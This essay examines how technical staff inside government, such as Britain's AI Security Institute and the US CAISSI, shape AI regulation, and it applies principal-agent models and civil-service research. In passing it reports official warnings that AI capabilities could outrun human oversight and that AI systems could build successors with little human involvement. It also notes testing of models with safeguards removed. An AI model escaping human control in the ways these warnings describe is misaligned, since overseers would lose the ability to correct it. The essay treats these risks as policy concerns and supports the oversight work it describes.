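# How technical staff inside government shape AI regulation

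## Who the technical staff are and what counts as influence

Technical staff in government are the officials, advisers and seconded experts whom a state employs for their knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI). Few of them can decide policy, since a rule takes effect only when a minister, president or legislature approves it. By then other people have usually chosen the problem, narrowed the options, written the text and gathered the evidence, and few politicians can check that work themselves on a subject as technical as AI. Since 2023 some governments have also run AI safety institutes, state-backed teams that test advanced AI models and advise government, usually without regulatory powers.

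In a recent British case, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the head of government, on Monday 30 November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his commitments to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. He also had a letter dated 29 November from the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read the MPs the directors' conclusion that, while "highly uncertain", they believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee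 and control them (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham, unlike anyone at the institute, had the right to create a Cabinet committee and to set the agenda of a G20 summit. When he used that right, he used words his officials had written. The resulting commitments were political and changed no law. More people handle a signed regulation, but ministers and staff divide the work in much the same way.

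### Authority, influence and things that resemble influence

Formal authority is the legal or constitutional right to make a decision. Informal influence is an effect on a decision by someone who has no right to make it and whom the decision-maker need not obey. A judge who strikes down a regulation exercises authority, because the minister has to obey the ruling. An adviser whom the minister is free to ignore has influence only when the minister acts differently because of the advice. One person can have both. An official has authority over the decisions a statute delegates to them and, at most, influence over the rest.

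Technical staff can have access to decision-makers and still have little influence on their decisions. The AI Security Institute advertises such access in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job posting from the summer of 2026 that describes the team as having "direct lines to No. 10". In the United States that year, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the department's own AI testing unit, then called CAISI, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the unit's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among people the president listened to, including the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and a former White House AI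 adviser. The unit's access, expertise and fresh evidence had no visible effect on the decision. The people who did affect it were also mostly using informal influence, since the decision formally belonged to Commerce.

Implementation means carrying out what someone else has decided. A team that runs the tests a minister has ordered does not influence the order by doing so. But implementation can be hard to separate from influence, because instructions leave gaps and whoever fills a gap makes a choice. A workable test is whether another competent official, given the same instructions, could have written a rule that required something different of companies. If so, the official who wrote the rule shaped the policy.

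Lobbying comes from people outside government who represent their own interests. When Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what governments should be doing, he gave them a chance to lobby. Technical staff have a duty to serve the government, but the difference is less clear in practice because many of them come from the same companies and some will go back.

### The kinds of staff

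Career officials stay when governments change. In Britain their role goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, and the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* quotes its description of permanent officers who would "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. The civil service's founding document therefore allowed officials some influence, within limits. Officials may argue against a course of action in private and draft the alternatives, but once the minister has chosen a lawful option, they have to carry it out.

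Political advisers arrive and leave with the politician they serve, and they may give party-political advice, which career officials may not. In Britain, where they are called special advisers, they can tell officials what the minister wants, but under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 they may not authorise public spending, manage permanent civil servants or exercise a minister's statutory powers.

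A seconded expert temporarily does an official's job while belonging to, or being paid by, another organisation. Most members of advisory bodies stay outside government and meet to make recommendations. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act limits these committees to giving advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. President Trump has asked one of them, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on AI risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

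A specialist unit is a government team organized around technical knowledge of AI, and it may include every kind of person just described. Its powers come from the law, which often gives it none. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American unit, although its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

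These categories describe posts better than they describe people. Jade Leung led a governance team at OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British institute and also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 to become the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to a new AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In the summer of 2026, a paper from the institute and advice from the Prime Minister's adviser could have come from the same person, so it would have been hard to tell which of the two channels mattered.

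### Where in the process staff can act

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can regulate it. In AI, the early signs are often in test results that only the developers and a few government teams have seen. The AI Security Institute examines leading models before their public release, so its staff can give warnings, such as the November letter, before the press or Parliament could.

Officials then frame the options. In Britain they do this in a "submission", a paper that sets out the choices and recommends one. A minister's private office decides which papers deserve attention first. Senior officials and ministers question how the drafters reached their view, partly to expose the trade-offs. The Institute for Government worries that an official who uses AI to write a first draft may rank some political principles above others without noticing. Officials who write the draft themselves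 can do the same. Staff probably have the most discretion at this stage and leave the least evidence of how they used it, since a minister cannot choose an option that the submission left out.

Drafting turns a decision into words and numbers. A minister may agree to regulate "the most powerful models", but a law needs a trigger that a company can check. One common choice is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which duties apply, and somebody has to pick the figure. Burnham's four principles are still short phrases without definitions. The Prime Minister's Office has said that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Unless other governments object, whoever writes those details will decide much of what it means for independent experts to "check" a developer.

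Technical staff supply evidence at every stage of regulation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, reports that the American unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Some covered unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This access makes the evidence valuable, but it also means that hardly any outsiders can check the results, so a minister who uses them has to trust the staff.

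A draft then goes to other departments, whose officials can delay it, weaken it or add to it. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and AI regulation to the enlarged business department. A British rule based on the institute's findings therefore has to involve both departments. In Washington, CAISI convened the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, to take part in tests and give feedback.

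Guidance comes last and attracts the least attention. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the American unit's duties, which include developing guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. These texts are not binding, but companies may follow them because following official guidance is an easy way to show they have been careful.

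### The specialist units and their names

The two best-known units have both changed their names, so older documents can mislead. The British unit grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The technology secretary announced its change to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The OECD mistakenly dates this change to January 2025. The American unit began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the unit's conversion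 into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had its present name, which replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| | UK institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, under the July 2026 reorganisation | Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); officials also have an informal line to a White House office, per ABC News |
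| Power to compel developers | None | None; tests rest on voluntary agreements |
| Money | £66m a year by the AI Security Institute's own account, before new funds promised in October 2026 | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan spread over two years, per Transformer |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of the UK institute's total, per Transformer |
| Leadership | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director, who also heads NIST |
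| Earlier names | Foundation Model Taskforce; AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer put it at a little over a sixth because it counted half of the loan as this year's money. The gap is about to widen because the British government promised the institute an additional £120m in its October budget, as Agence France-Presse reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

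Two other British developments are relevant to the table. The AI Taskforce, set up in July 2026 under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, is close to the Prime Minister and leads overall AI strategy, so the institute is no longer the only specialist team at the centre of government. Ministers have also proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that this clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, already has a broadly similar legal footing, since it supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

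### How to tell whether staff made a difference

Influence is documented when a record links a specific staff contribution to a specific change in a decision. If the record shows only titles, meetings or seating plans, influence has to be inferred, and the inference is often weak. Researchers have four main ways to establish the missing connection, and Burnham's November commitments are a fair test of each.

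Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step from dated records. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' judgement that AI looked "largely peripheral" to Burnham's plans when he took office in July. In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The calls to the companies followed on Saturday, the letter was dated Sunday, and the speech was on Monday. This order is equally consistent with the letter having persuaded the Prime Minister and with his having made up his mind by Saturday and wanting something on paper that he could publish. Process tracing tends to overstate the influence of people who write dated documents and to miss that of people who talk. His office mentions conversations with the institute "over recent days", and these may have mattered more than the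 letter.

Comparing texts gives firmer evidence, but only of where the wording came from. Burnham's key sentence to the MPs came from the directors' letter, and he said so. This doesn't show that the letter changed the policy, because politicians also quote experts to support what they already intend to do. For most rules, the earlier drafts stay secret, and even a full set would leave out options that officials never wrote down because they expected a refusal. If staff propose only what the minister will accept, nearly all their proposals will be adopted, so a simple count of adopted proposals will overstate the influence of very obedient officials.

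Interviews can reveal what documents don't, but they depend on people with reasons to shade the story. Much of the public knowledge about the American centre rests on unnamed sources. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, for instance, relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House, where an official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press about the centre's informal line to the White House feared political interference with its findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Praise on the record is no more reliable. The Cabinet Office wrote that Leung had "helped shape" the government's approach to advanced AI. That may well be true, but people write such things when a colleague steps down, and the statement doesn't link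 her advice to any particular regulation. Career officials have an incentive to understate their influence, because their position depends on the minister being seen to decide.

The hardest method is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Comparing countries helps a little. Britain and the United States both have expert testing units, and the British one seems to have more influence, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the staff. Even within a single case, it is hard to separate one cause from another. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week, attributes Burnham's change of mind to the cyberattack and the letter together, while Andrew McDonald of Politico points to Downing Street's need to show that it has a grip on the issue. If the attack alone would have led to a speech on AI, then by this test the letter had no influence,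 even though Burnham read from it.

The letter's influence is easier to judge with narrower questions. Burnham would probably have said something about AI that week without the letter, but it is less clear that he would have warned MPs about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement. An attack on a benefits department gives no obvious reason to raise that subject. The directors raised it in their letter. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also have raised it on the Saturday; the Prime Minister's Office published Burnham's questions to them but not their answers.

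## Why knowledge gives subordinates power

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of experts' power over their masters in an essay on bureaucracy published shortly after his death in 1920. He argued that a political master facing a trained official is like a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. By Weber's account, Frederick the Great's orders to abolish serfdom failed because Prussian officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's warning that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance".

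Weber meant two kinds of knowledge, technical training and what officials learn on the job from files and cases. He noticed that officials protect the second kind by keeping it secret. A government AI unit has both, since some of its staff have built AI models and its files hold model test results that nobody outside has seen.

He also saw a weakness in the argument, which is that being indispensable doesn't make a group powerful. Ancient economies depended on slaves, but slaves did not rule them. So there has to be some mechanism by which an official's knowledge changes a decision that legally belongs to someone else. Economists and political scientists have since worked out several, and the three below lead to different predictions about when a minister loses control.

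### Approving what one cannot check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Someone who has real authority without formal authority has the strongest form of informal influence. They wrote mainly about companies, but their model applies to a minister and an official with little change.

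A minister and an official face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that an uninformed minister would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Both investigate, and the minister learns the consequences of every project with probability E, the official with probability e. If she learns them, she chooses her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he learns them, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. The official's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e.

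Two ministers with the same legal power can differ greatly in how often their officials' proposals decide the outcome. If one minister knows the field and has time to read, so that E = 0.8, and the official has e = 0.5, the official's proposal decides in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. If the other has a dozen other subjects to handle, so that E = 0.1, and works with a specialist for whom e = 0.9, the specialist's proposal decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases.

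Whether the second minister should mind depends on α, the share of her best possible benefit that she can expect from the official's favourite project. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the two have the same favourite. If α = 0.6, the official gets something she would not have chosen in 0.81 × 0.4, or about a third, of all cases. Counting her best outcome as 1 and ignoring the time she spends, she can expect 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the well-informed minister. If α = 1, she can expect 0.91, slightly more than the well-informed minister's 0.90. Staff whose proposals are nearly always approved may simply want what the minister wants.

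E and e also affect each other. The official works on a question until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where b is the benefit he gets from seeing his favourite option adopted. The more the minister checks, the less often the official's work counts and the less of it he does. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organization can gain from overloading its superiors somewhat, because a superior with too much to do can credibly promise not to interfere. That may be good management in a company, but it is more awkward in a democracy, since voters chose the minister and had no say over the official.

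In the same model, experts can have a reason to keep ministers uninformed. Suppose an official can make it easier for the minister to investigate a subject by explaining it to her. If she then decides for herself, he can expect only a share β of his benefit b. He gains from explaining when β is greater than e. An official with e = 0.9 gains from teaching the minister only if he expects to keep more than nine-tenths of his benefit when she decides for herself. If the official had the legal right to decide, the minister could not overrule him, and in the basic model he would always benefit from her knowing more.

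### Listening to a biased adviser

Often an official has no project to propose and only describes the situation to the minister. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much she can learn from him when any claim is equally easy for him to make and she cannot check it. A survey chapter, *Signaling Games* (2007), illustrates their model with spending on a public project. The minister and her adviser both want to spend roughly the right amount, but the adviser always wants to spend a little more than she does.

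An AI version might concern how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The minister's ideal strictness is ω. The adviser knows ω, but the minister knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She picks a strictness a, and her loss is (a − ω)², so large errors hurt far more than small ones. The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)², so he wants the rule to be stricter than she does by b, his bias. (This b is separate from the benefit b in the previous model; both papers use the letter.) He may be biased in good faith, for example because he gives more weight to the risks than she does.

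With b = 0.1, he can't credibly report an exact number. If the right answer is 0.5 and she believes whatever he says, he will say 0.6. If she expects this and subtracts 0.1, he will say 0.7, and so on. He can credibly report only a rough category, because exaggerating then means moving up a whole category, which may take the rule further than even he would like. The most messages he can convey is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.1, the expression is 0.4 when N = 2 and 1.2 when N = 3, so he can convey two messages, in effect "low" and "high".

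The line between the two messages, t, follows from his incentives. On hearing "low" she picks the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. When the truth lies exactly at t, he must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would move the line. His preferred rule, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses, which gives t = 0.3. "Low" covers 0 to 0.3 and leads to a rule of 0.15, while "high" covers 0.3 to 1 and leads to a rule of 0.65. An adviser who leans towards strictness is therefore more informative when he says that little needs doing than when he raises an alarm, because "high" covers 70% of the possibilities.

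Each interval adds its length cubed, divided by 12, to the minister's expected loss. The total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even two crude messages cut the expected loss by more than half.

She could do better by letting the adviser decide. He would then set the rule at ω + 0.1, which is wrong from her point of view by 0.1 every time. Her loss would be b² = 0.01, a third of her loss when she listens to him and decides herself. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) established the general result that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless their disagreement is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. An official who expects a veto shapes his proposals to avoid it,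 so they reflect less of what he knows.

The trade-off shifts as the bias grows, as these figures from the same formulas show.

| Bias b | Distinguishable messages | Minister's loss if she listens and decides | Minister's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

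Putting a neutral mediator between a minister and her adviser hardly helps her. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives a formula, due to Goltsman and colleagues, for a minister who hears only the recommendation of an optimally designed mediator. Her loss is b(1 − b)/3 for any bias b up to one half. At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.030, compared with 0.031 for direct conversation.

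*Signaling Games* points out that in this model a useless conversation is always one possible outcome, even between people with identical aims. If the minister expects the advice to be noise and ignores it, the adviser has no reason to offer anything better. An adviser who wants the same action whatever the facts cannot inform anyone. For example, a scientist known for demanding the strictest available rule regardless of the test results has no way to raise an alarm. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in one proof and repaired it, and the theorem still holds.

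In Dessein's model, the minister gives the official power voluntarily, because she benefits from doing so. In practice the law often prevents her from transferring the decision, and an informal promise to sign whatever the official writes is hard to keep. Once he has proposed 0.6, she can work out that the truth is 0.5 and will want to write that instead. If he expects this, he will stop being precise. Aghion and Tirole describe how a superior who deals with many subordinates can get round this problem by building a reputation for overruling them only in important matters.

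### Offering a single option

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found a source of power that needs no secret knowledge. They studied public spending put to a vote. An agency proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget takes effect that may be far too small for most of them. The agency can then obtain much more than the typical voter would have chosen, because the only alternative is worse.

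On the same scale of strictness, suppose the minister's ideal rule is 0.5 and the existing law is 0.1. If she judges proposals only by their distance from her ideal, she will accept anything up to 0.9, which, like the existing law, is 0.4 away from it. An official who wants 0.8 proposes it and gets it, while one who wants 0.95 proposes 0.9. In both cases, she may be right to sign even if she knows exactly what the official is doing.

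The official's power depends partly on how bad the existing law is for the minister. If the law already stood at 0.4, she would accept nothing above 0.6, and the official, who wants 0.8, would have to settle for that. His power also depends on her inability to amend the text. Ministers, unlike voters in a referendum, can send a draft back, but redrafting takes time and skilled people. Suppose the burden of getting a new draft at her ideal point were equivalent to a shift of 0.1 on the scale. She would then reject anything above 0.6, however bad the existing law. If the burden were 0.3 or more, the official would get his 0.8 again. Technical knowledge therefore adds to his power, because the fewer people can write a workable definition of an advanced AI model, the harder it is to replace his draft.

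The discussion so far takes the official's expertise and opinions as given. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) that the two tend to go together. Learning a policy field is hard work that government salaries seldom reward, so people who don't care about the policy, the slackers, won't do it. People who care a great deal will, provided they expect to stay long enough, and have enough discretion, to use what they learn. A legislature that wants expert officials therefore has to give secure jobs and real discretion to people with strong views. Aghion and Tirole's effort condition has a similar implication, since an official with a larger stake in the outcome investigates more.

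If Gailmard and Patty are right, a minister usually has to choose between a biased expert and a neutral official who hasn't learned the subject. In the numerical example, she is better off with the expert. The neutral official leaves her with a loss of 0.083, while the expert, whose bias is 0.1, reduces it to 0.031 if she listens to him and 0.01 if he decides. The argument fits AI imperfectly because it works best for knowledge that has little value outside government, and AI companies pay very well for what specialists know. Many specialists learned the subject at a company's expense, so strong views probably have less effect on who becomes an expert than on who will accept a government salary afterwards.

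### Where the models break down

The examples so far have one official and one minister, but adding a second official can change the result a great deal. Suppose the minister who wants 0.5 under an existing law of 0.1 also gets a draft from a rival official who wants 0.4. The first official can no longer get 0.8, because the minister prefers 0.4 to anything above 0.6. If the officials can revise their drafts in reply to each other, both drafts will move towards 0.5. But a rival who wants 0.9 doesn't help the minister, because his draft is worse for her than the one she already has. Two teams that hired from the same companies and share the same worries may be closer to this second case, even if they look independent on an organization chart.

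Hierarchy can have a similar effect. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior's filtering can make the junior's reports more credible. Over some range of disagreement, the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it, which reverses Dessein's conclusion. The result is also a defence of the often-criticised practice of passing technical advice through generalist managers, but only where the managers' bias is opposite to that of the technical staff.

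Evidence that the minister can check removes much of the adviser's advantage. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older line of work, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In that work, the minister can learn from the adviser's silence. Suppose he wants strict rules and holds a test report that anyone could verify. If the report shows great danger, he publishes it. A minister who sees no report therefore concludes that the danger is less than great, so an adviser whose report shows fairly serious danger gains by publishing too. The same reasoning then applies to each milder finding, down to the mildest. This reasoning fails if the minister can't tell whether the adviser ran a test, or if nobody she trusts can read the result. Both are real possibilities with tests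 of unreleased AI models.

People also tend to be more honest than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, summarise laboratory experiments in which volunteers passed on less information as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often more than the theory's most informative equilibrium allows. They then had eight language models play the adviser. The models mostly announced the true value plus their assigned bias, which a listener can subtract. At a bias of 0.12, where the theory allows two messages, the seven models with usable output conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. Career officials have professional rules about candour, and most advise the same minister repeatedly, so Crawford and Sobel's figures probably understate how much information they pass on.

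Having to face a minister again disciplines advisers only if she can eventually compare their claims with events. A forecast that models will soon be able to break into a certain kind of network may be proved right or wrong within months. A warning that people could lose control of AI altogether may stay untested for years, and if a government acts on it and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the warning was mistaken or the action worked. Staff can build a record on the first kind of claim and use it to win trust for the second, and a minister has no obvious way to tell how much of that trust is justified.

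The most serious limit is that the superior has to care about the facts. In the two models based on information, she listens only because being wrong about them would leave her worse off. A president who wants a certain outcome for reasons unrelated to the technical facts loses nothing by ignoring the people who know them. The American export controls on two Anthropic models look like such a case, since CAISI's tests apparently did little to shape them. The president may also have cared about the facts but preferred other people's version of them, in which case the controls would be an example of competition between advisers.

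Superiors can dismiss or move experts as well as ignore them. Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that the threat of dismissal makes officials more obedient now but gives them less reason to spend years learning a subject, so the next superior inherits a staff that is easier to command but knows less. The threat may not even produce much obedience in AI, where a dismissed specialist can often find better-paid work.

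### What the models predict for AI rules

If Aghion and Tirole are right, staff will have far more control over the details of AI rules than over whether the rules exist. Ministers can usually form their own view on whether to regulate a large industry, what it would do to jobs and how allies would react, but almost never on the right compute threshold or the exact definition of a safeguard. Officials working on a single bill would therefore lose arguments about its scope but win nearly all of those about its numbers. Evidence that ministers rewrite thresholds as often as headline policies would count heavily against Aghion and Tirole's account.

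Urgency should help staff who have a draft ready. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can start checking a proposal only when it arrives, while each day of delay makes it less useful. The sooner the proposal will be out of date, the less she checks, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it immediately. AI developers release new models every few months, and a cyberattack can leave only days to respond. An official whose proposal the minister would dislike therefore has a motive to submit it late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who understands this may treat lateness as a warning sign and check more carefully.

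Staff can be expected to give warnings in a few broad grades, with finer distinctions when they and their ministers largely agree. After an election that brings in a government with different priorities, the same experts should become less able to convey degrees of danger, even if they are as honest as before. This is difficult to test because busy ministers like short summaries whatever their officials' biases, so a three-level risk rating doesn't by itself show that differing priorities made the warnings less precise. A change in the precision of one team's warnings from one minister to the next would be better evidence, but finding it would require access to private papers.

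Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that drafters matter most for a country's first AI law. The minister will accept the widest range of drafts when there are almost no rules and she wants some. Alarming news widens that range further. If her ideal rule moves from 0.5 to 0.7 while the law stays at 0.1, she will accept anything up to the top of the scale. Once a reasonable law is in place, she can tolerate keeping it, so the same officials can obtain only small changes. Officials who prefer the existing law can keep it in place longer by taking their time over drafting an alternative.

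Divided responsibility, such as Britain's split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, could weaken or strengthen subordinates' power. Aghion and Tirole expect vetoes to be more likely when several superiors must each consent and their aims differ, but they also think a subordinate may be able to play superiors off against one another when the superiors decide more collegially. The models don't show which effect will be stronger in Britain.

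They do suggest a way to tell whether staff get their influence from what they know or from what they write. If the British institute's influence rests on information that only it has, a second well-informed team, such as the AI Taskforce, should weaken that influence just by telling the Prime Minister something different. If it rests on control of the draft, a second opinion will change little until the other team can give him its own finished text.

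## What research on other policy fields found

Formal models usually assume that officials know the subject and prefer a particular outcome. Researchers who interviewed officials or worked beside them often found that they knew little about the subject and had only weak preferences about the outcome. Many had been in the job for less than two years, had not done similar work before, and spent much of their time working out what the minister would accept. They still had a large effect on policy, so Weber's account of expert power can explain only part of officials' influence.

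### Filling in vague instructions

Page and Jenkins (2005) interviewed 140 middle-ranking British civil servants, below the senior civil service, for their book *Policy bureaucracy*. These officials often worked from very broad instructions. *How Policy is Really Made* (Page, 2006) describes a team that redesigned the formula for government grants to local authorities. Ministers seem to have told the team little more than that the system should be "fairer" and "more easily understandable". These aims conflict because a formula that allows for more local differences is harder to understand. Another official had to decide for himself what a white paper on a major public service should cover.

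Officials could not easily ask for clearer orders. They had to develop a proposal until it reached a natural point for requesting a "steer", an indication of direction that the minister could later change. One way to ask was to present alternatives, and most interviewees mentioned that some of these might be straw men. A minister choosing between one serious option and two weak ones is in a similar position to Romer and Rosenthal's voters, though here the official is usually trying to offer what the minister wants. Between steers, officials looked for clues in speeches, newspapers and select committee reports.

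Page and Jenkins call this habit of seeking approval from above "invited authority", and they pair it with "improvised expertise". The interviewees had been in their posts for 17 months on average, and only 4 of 90 had stayed longer than three years. About 69% had previously done a different kind of work. One man with no policy experience had to write regulations for a prominent agency. He got help from the department's solicitor and from his colleague's uncle, who was an MP.

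Much of these officials' influence therefore came from having the job of writing. They worked mainly on what Page calls policy lines (strategies for particular problems) and measures (specific legal instruments). A change in a measure can decide whether a law works at all. For example, a dangerous dogs law can be powerful or hardly apply to anything, depending on how it defines a dangerous dog. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that staff control details more than general direction. But in Page's account, the minister often wasn't interested in the details, and the official had only just learned them.

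The officials behind the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which covered seizing criminals' assets, were an exception. Some had worked in the field for a long time, and Page credits them with starting the whole policy, including ideas that the Labour Party adopted for its 2001 manifesto. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that officials need lasting knowledge of a subject to put something new on the agenda, though they can work out the details of someone else's policy without it.

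In a review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, 't Hart (2006) found this picture of loyal, sensible officials too good to be true. The interviews lasted only 20 minutes, and Page and Jenkins did not interview the officials' superiors. An official who had misled a minister could easily have left that out. 't Hart still supported the main findings, partly because of his own research in Dutch ministries.

In *Policy without politicians*, Page (2012) started from specific decisions, using documents and interviews with more than 90 officials to trace 52 decrees made between 2005 and 2008 in France, Britain, Germany, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. Decrees are laws that the executive makes without full legislative scrutiny, so they would be a good place for officials to take over policy quietly. According to Hogwood's (2013) review of the book, politicians or their advisers were actively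 involved in 40% of the decrees, or about 21, which was more than Page had expected. Page found little evidence that officials were pursuing their own agenda. They generally told politicians about anything controversial.

The remaining 60% does not measure staff influence. In some cases, an earlier decision or another authority's decision had left officials no choice. In others, officials had discretion but did what they thought their political superiors wanted. Page called the chapter on Britain "Bureaucrats and Imaginary Ministers". An official who misjudges what the minister wants still influences policy, and neither the official nor the minister may ever learn of the mistake.

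Swedish officials had to guess much less. Page describes how the state secretary, a political appointee, met even fairly junior officials every week, so they knew throughout what their political leaders wanted. The "direct lines to No. 10" that Britain's AI Security Institute advertises could have a similar effect. Regular contact gives staff more chances to persuade a prime minister, but it also leaves them less to decide by themselves.

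Recent British evidence suggests that officials often guess wrongly about what ministers want. *When trust is lost* (Keenan and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with ministers, special advisers and civil servants, and concludes that ministers' trust in the civil service has collapsed. Interviewees described officials who agreed to impossible requests and then went quiet, withheld bad news, or responded to a minister's throwaway remark with new trackers and update meetings. Keenan and Thomas did not check these perceptions by observation, so they can't show how common any of this is. If they are right, a record that "the minister asked for" something may show only that an official read too much into a remark. Page mentions an extreme case in which the Scottish Office seems to have believed that the secretary of state had approved the Scottish Parliament project. Nobody could find a record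 of the approval, and by then he had died.

### Evidence that fits the story

Alex Stevens, a criminologist, spent six months in 2009 as a policy adviser in a British government team that worked on social policy and criminal justice. *Telling policy stories* (Stevens 2011) combines his notes on what he saw with interviews of five colleagues. Stevens told his own team that he planned to write about the work but did not seek consent from everyone he observed, partly because asking might have changed how they behaved.

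Stevens's colleagues believed in using evidence and had far too much of it. He counted 15 kinds in their discussions, including academic studies, opinion polls, consultants' reports and the television series *The Wire*. They usually searched with Google. Little of what they found answered their questions, such as what a measure would cost and whom it might harm. They had to be selective, and they tended to choose evidence that supported a clear story leading to the proposed policy.

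For one document, Stevens had to write a short section on the scale of a social problem in money terms. The research was very uncertain, so he added caveats. Colleagues quickly removed them, and he put some back whenever the draft returned to him. An analyst in another department then objected to the figures because they might conflict with his own unit's publications. The colleague in charge, whom Stevens calls Phillip, replied that the figures were reliable because an academic had produced them. Stevens, who was that academic, said he would never have published them without the caveats. Phillip told him, "We don't want to overclaim, but we need to sell the policy." The published version used a headline estimate that had no supporting evidence but had appeared in an earlier government report. It kept some of the caveats in an annex.

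Training encouraged the same habits. An induction session taught new staff to make "killer charts", graphs with few categories and carefully chosen data that made the policy message obvious at a glance. Stevens knew he had made one when a senior official used his chart to argue for faster action. This was influence by the definition used so far, since a middle-ranking adviser's choice of data changed what a superior argued for.

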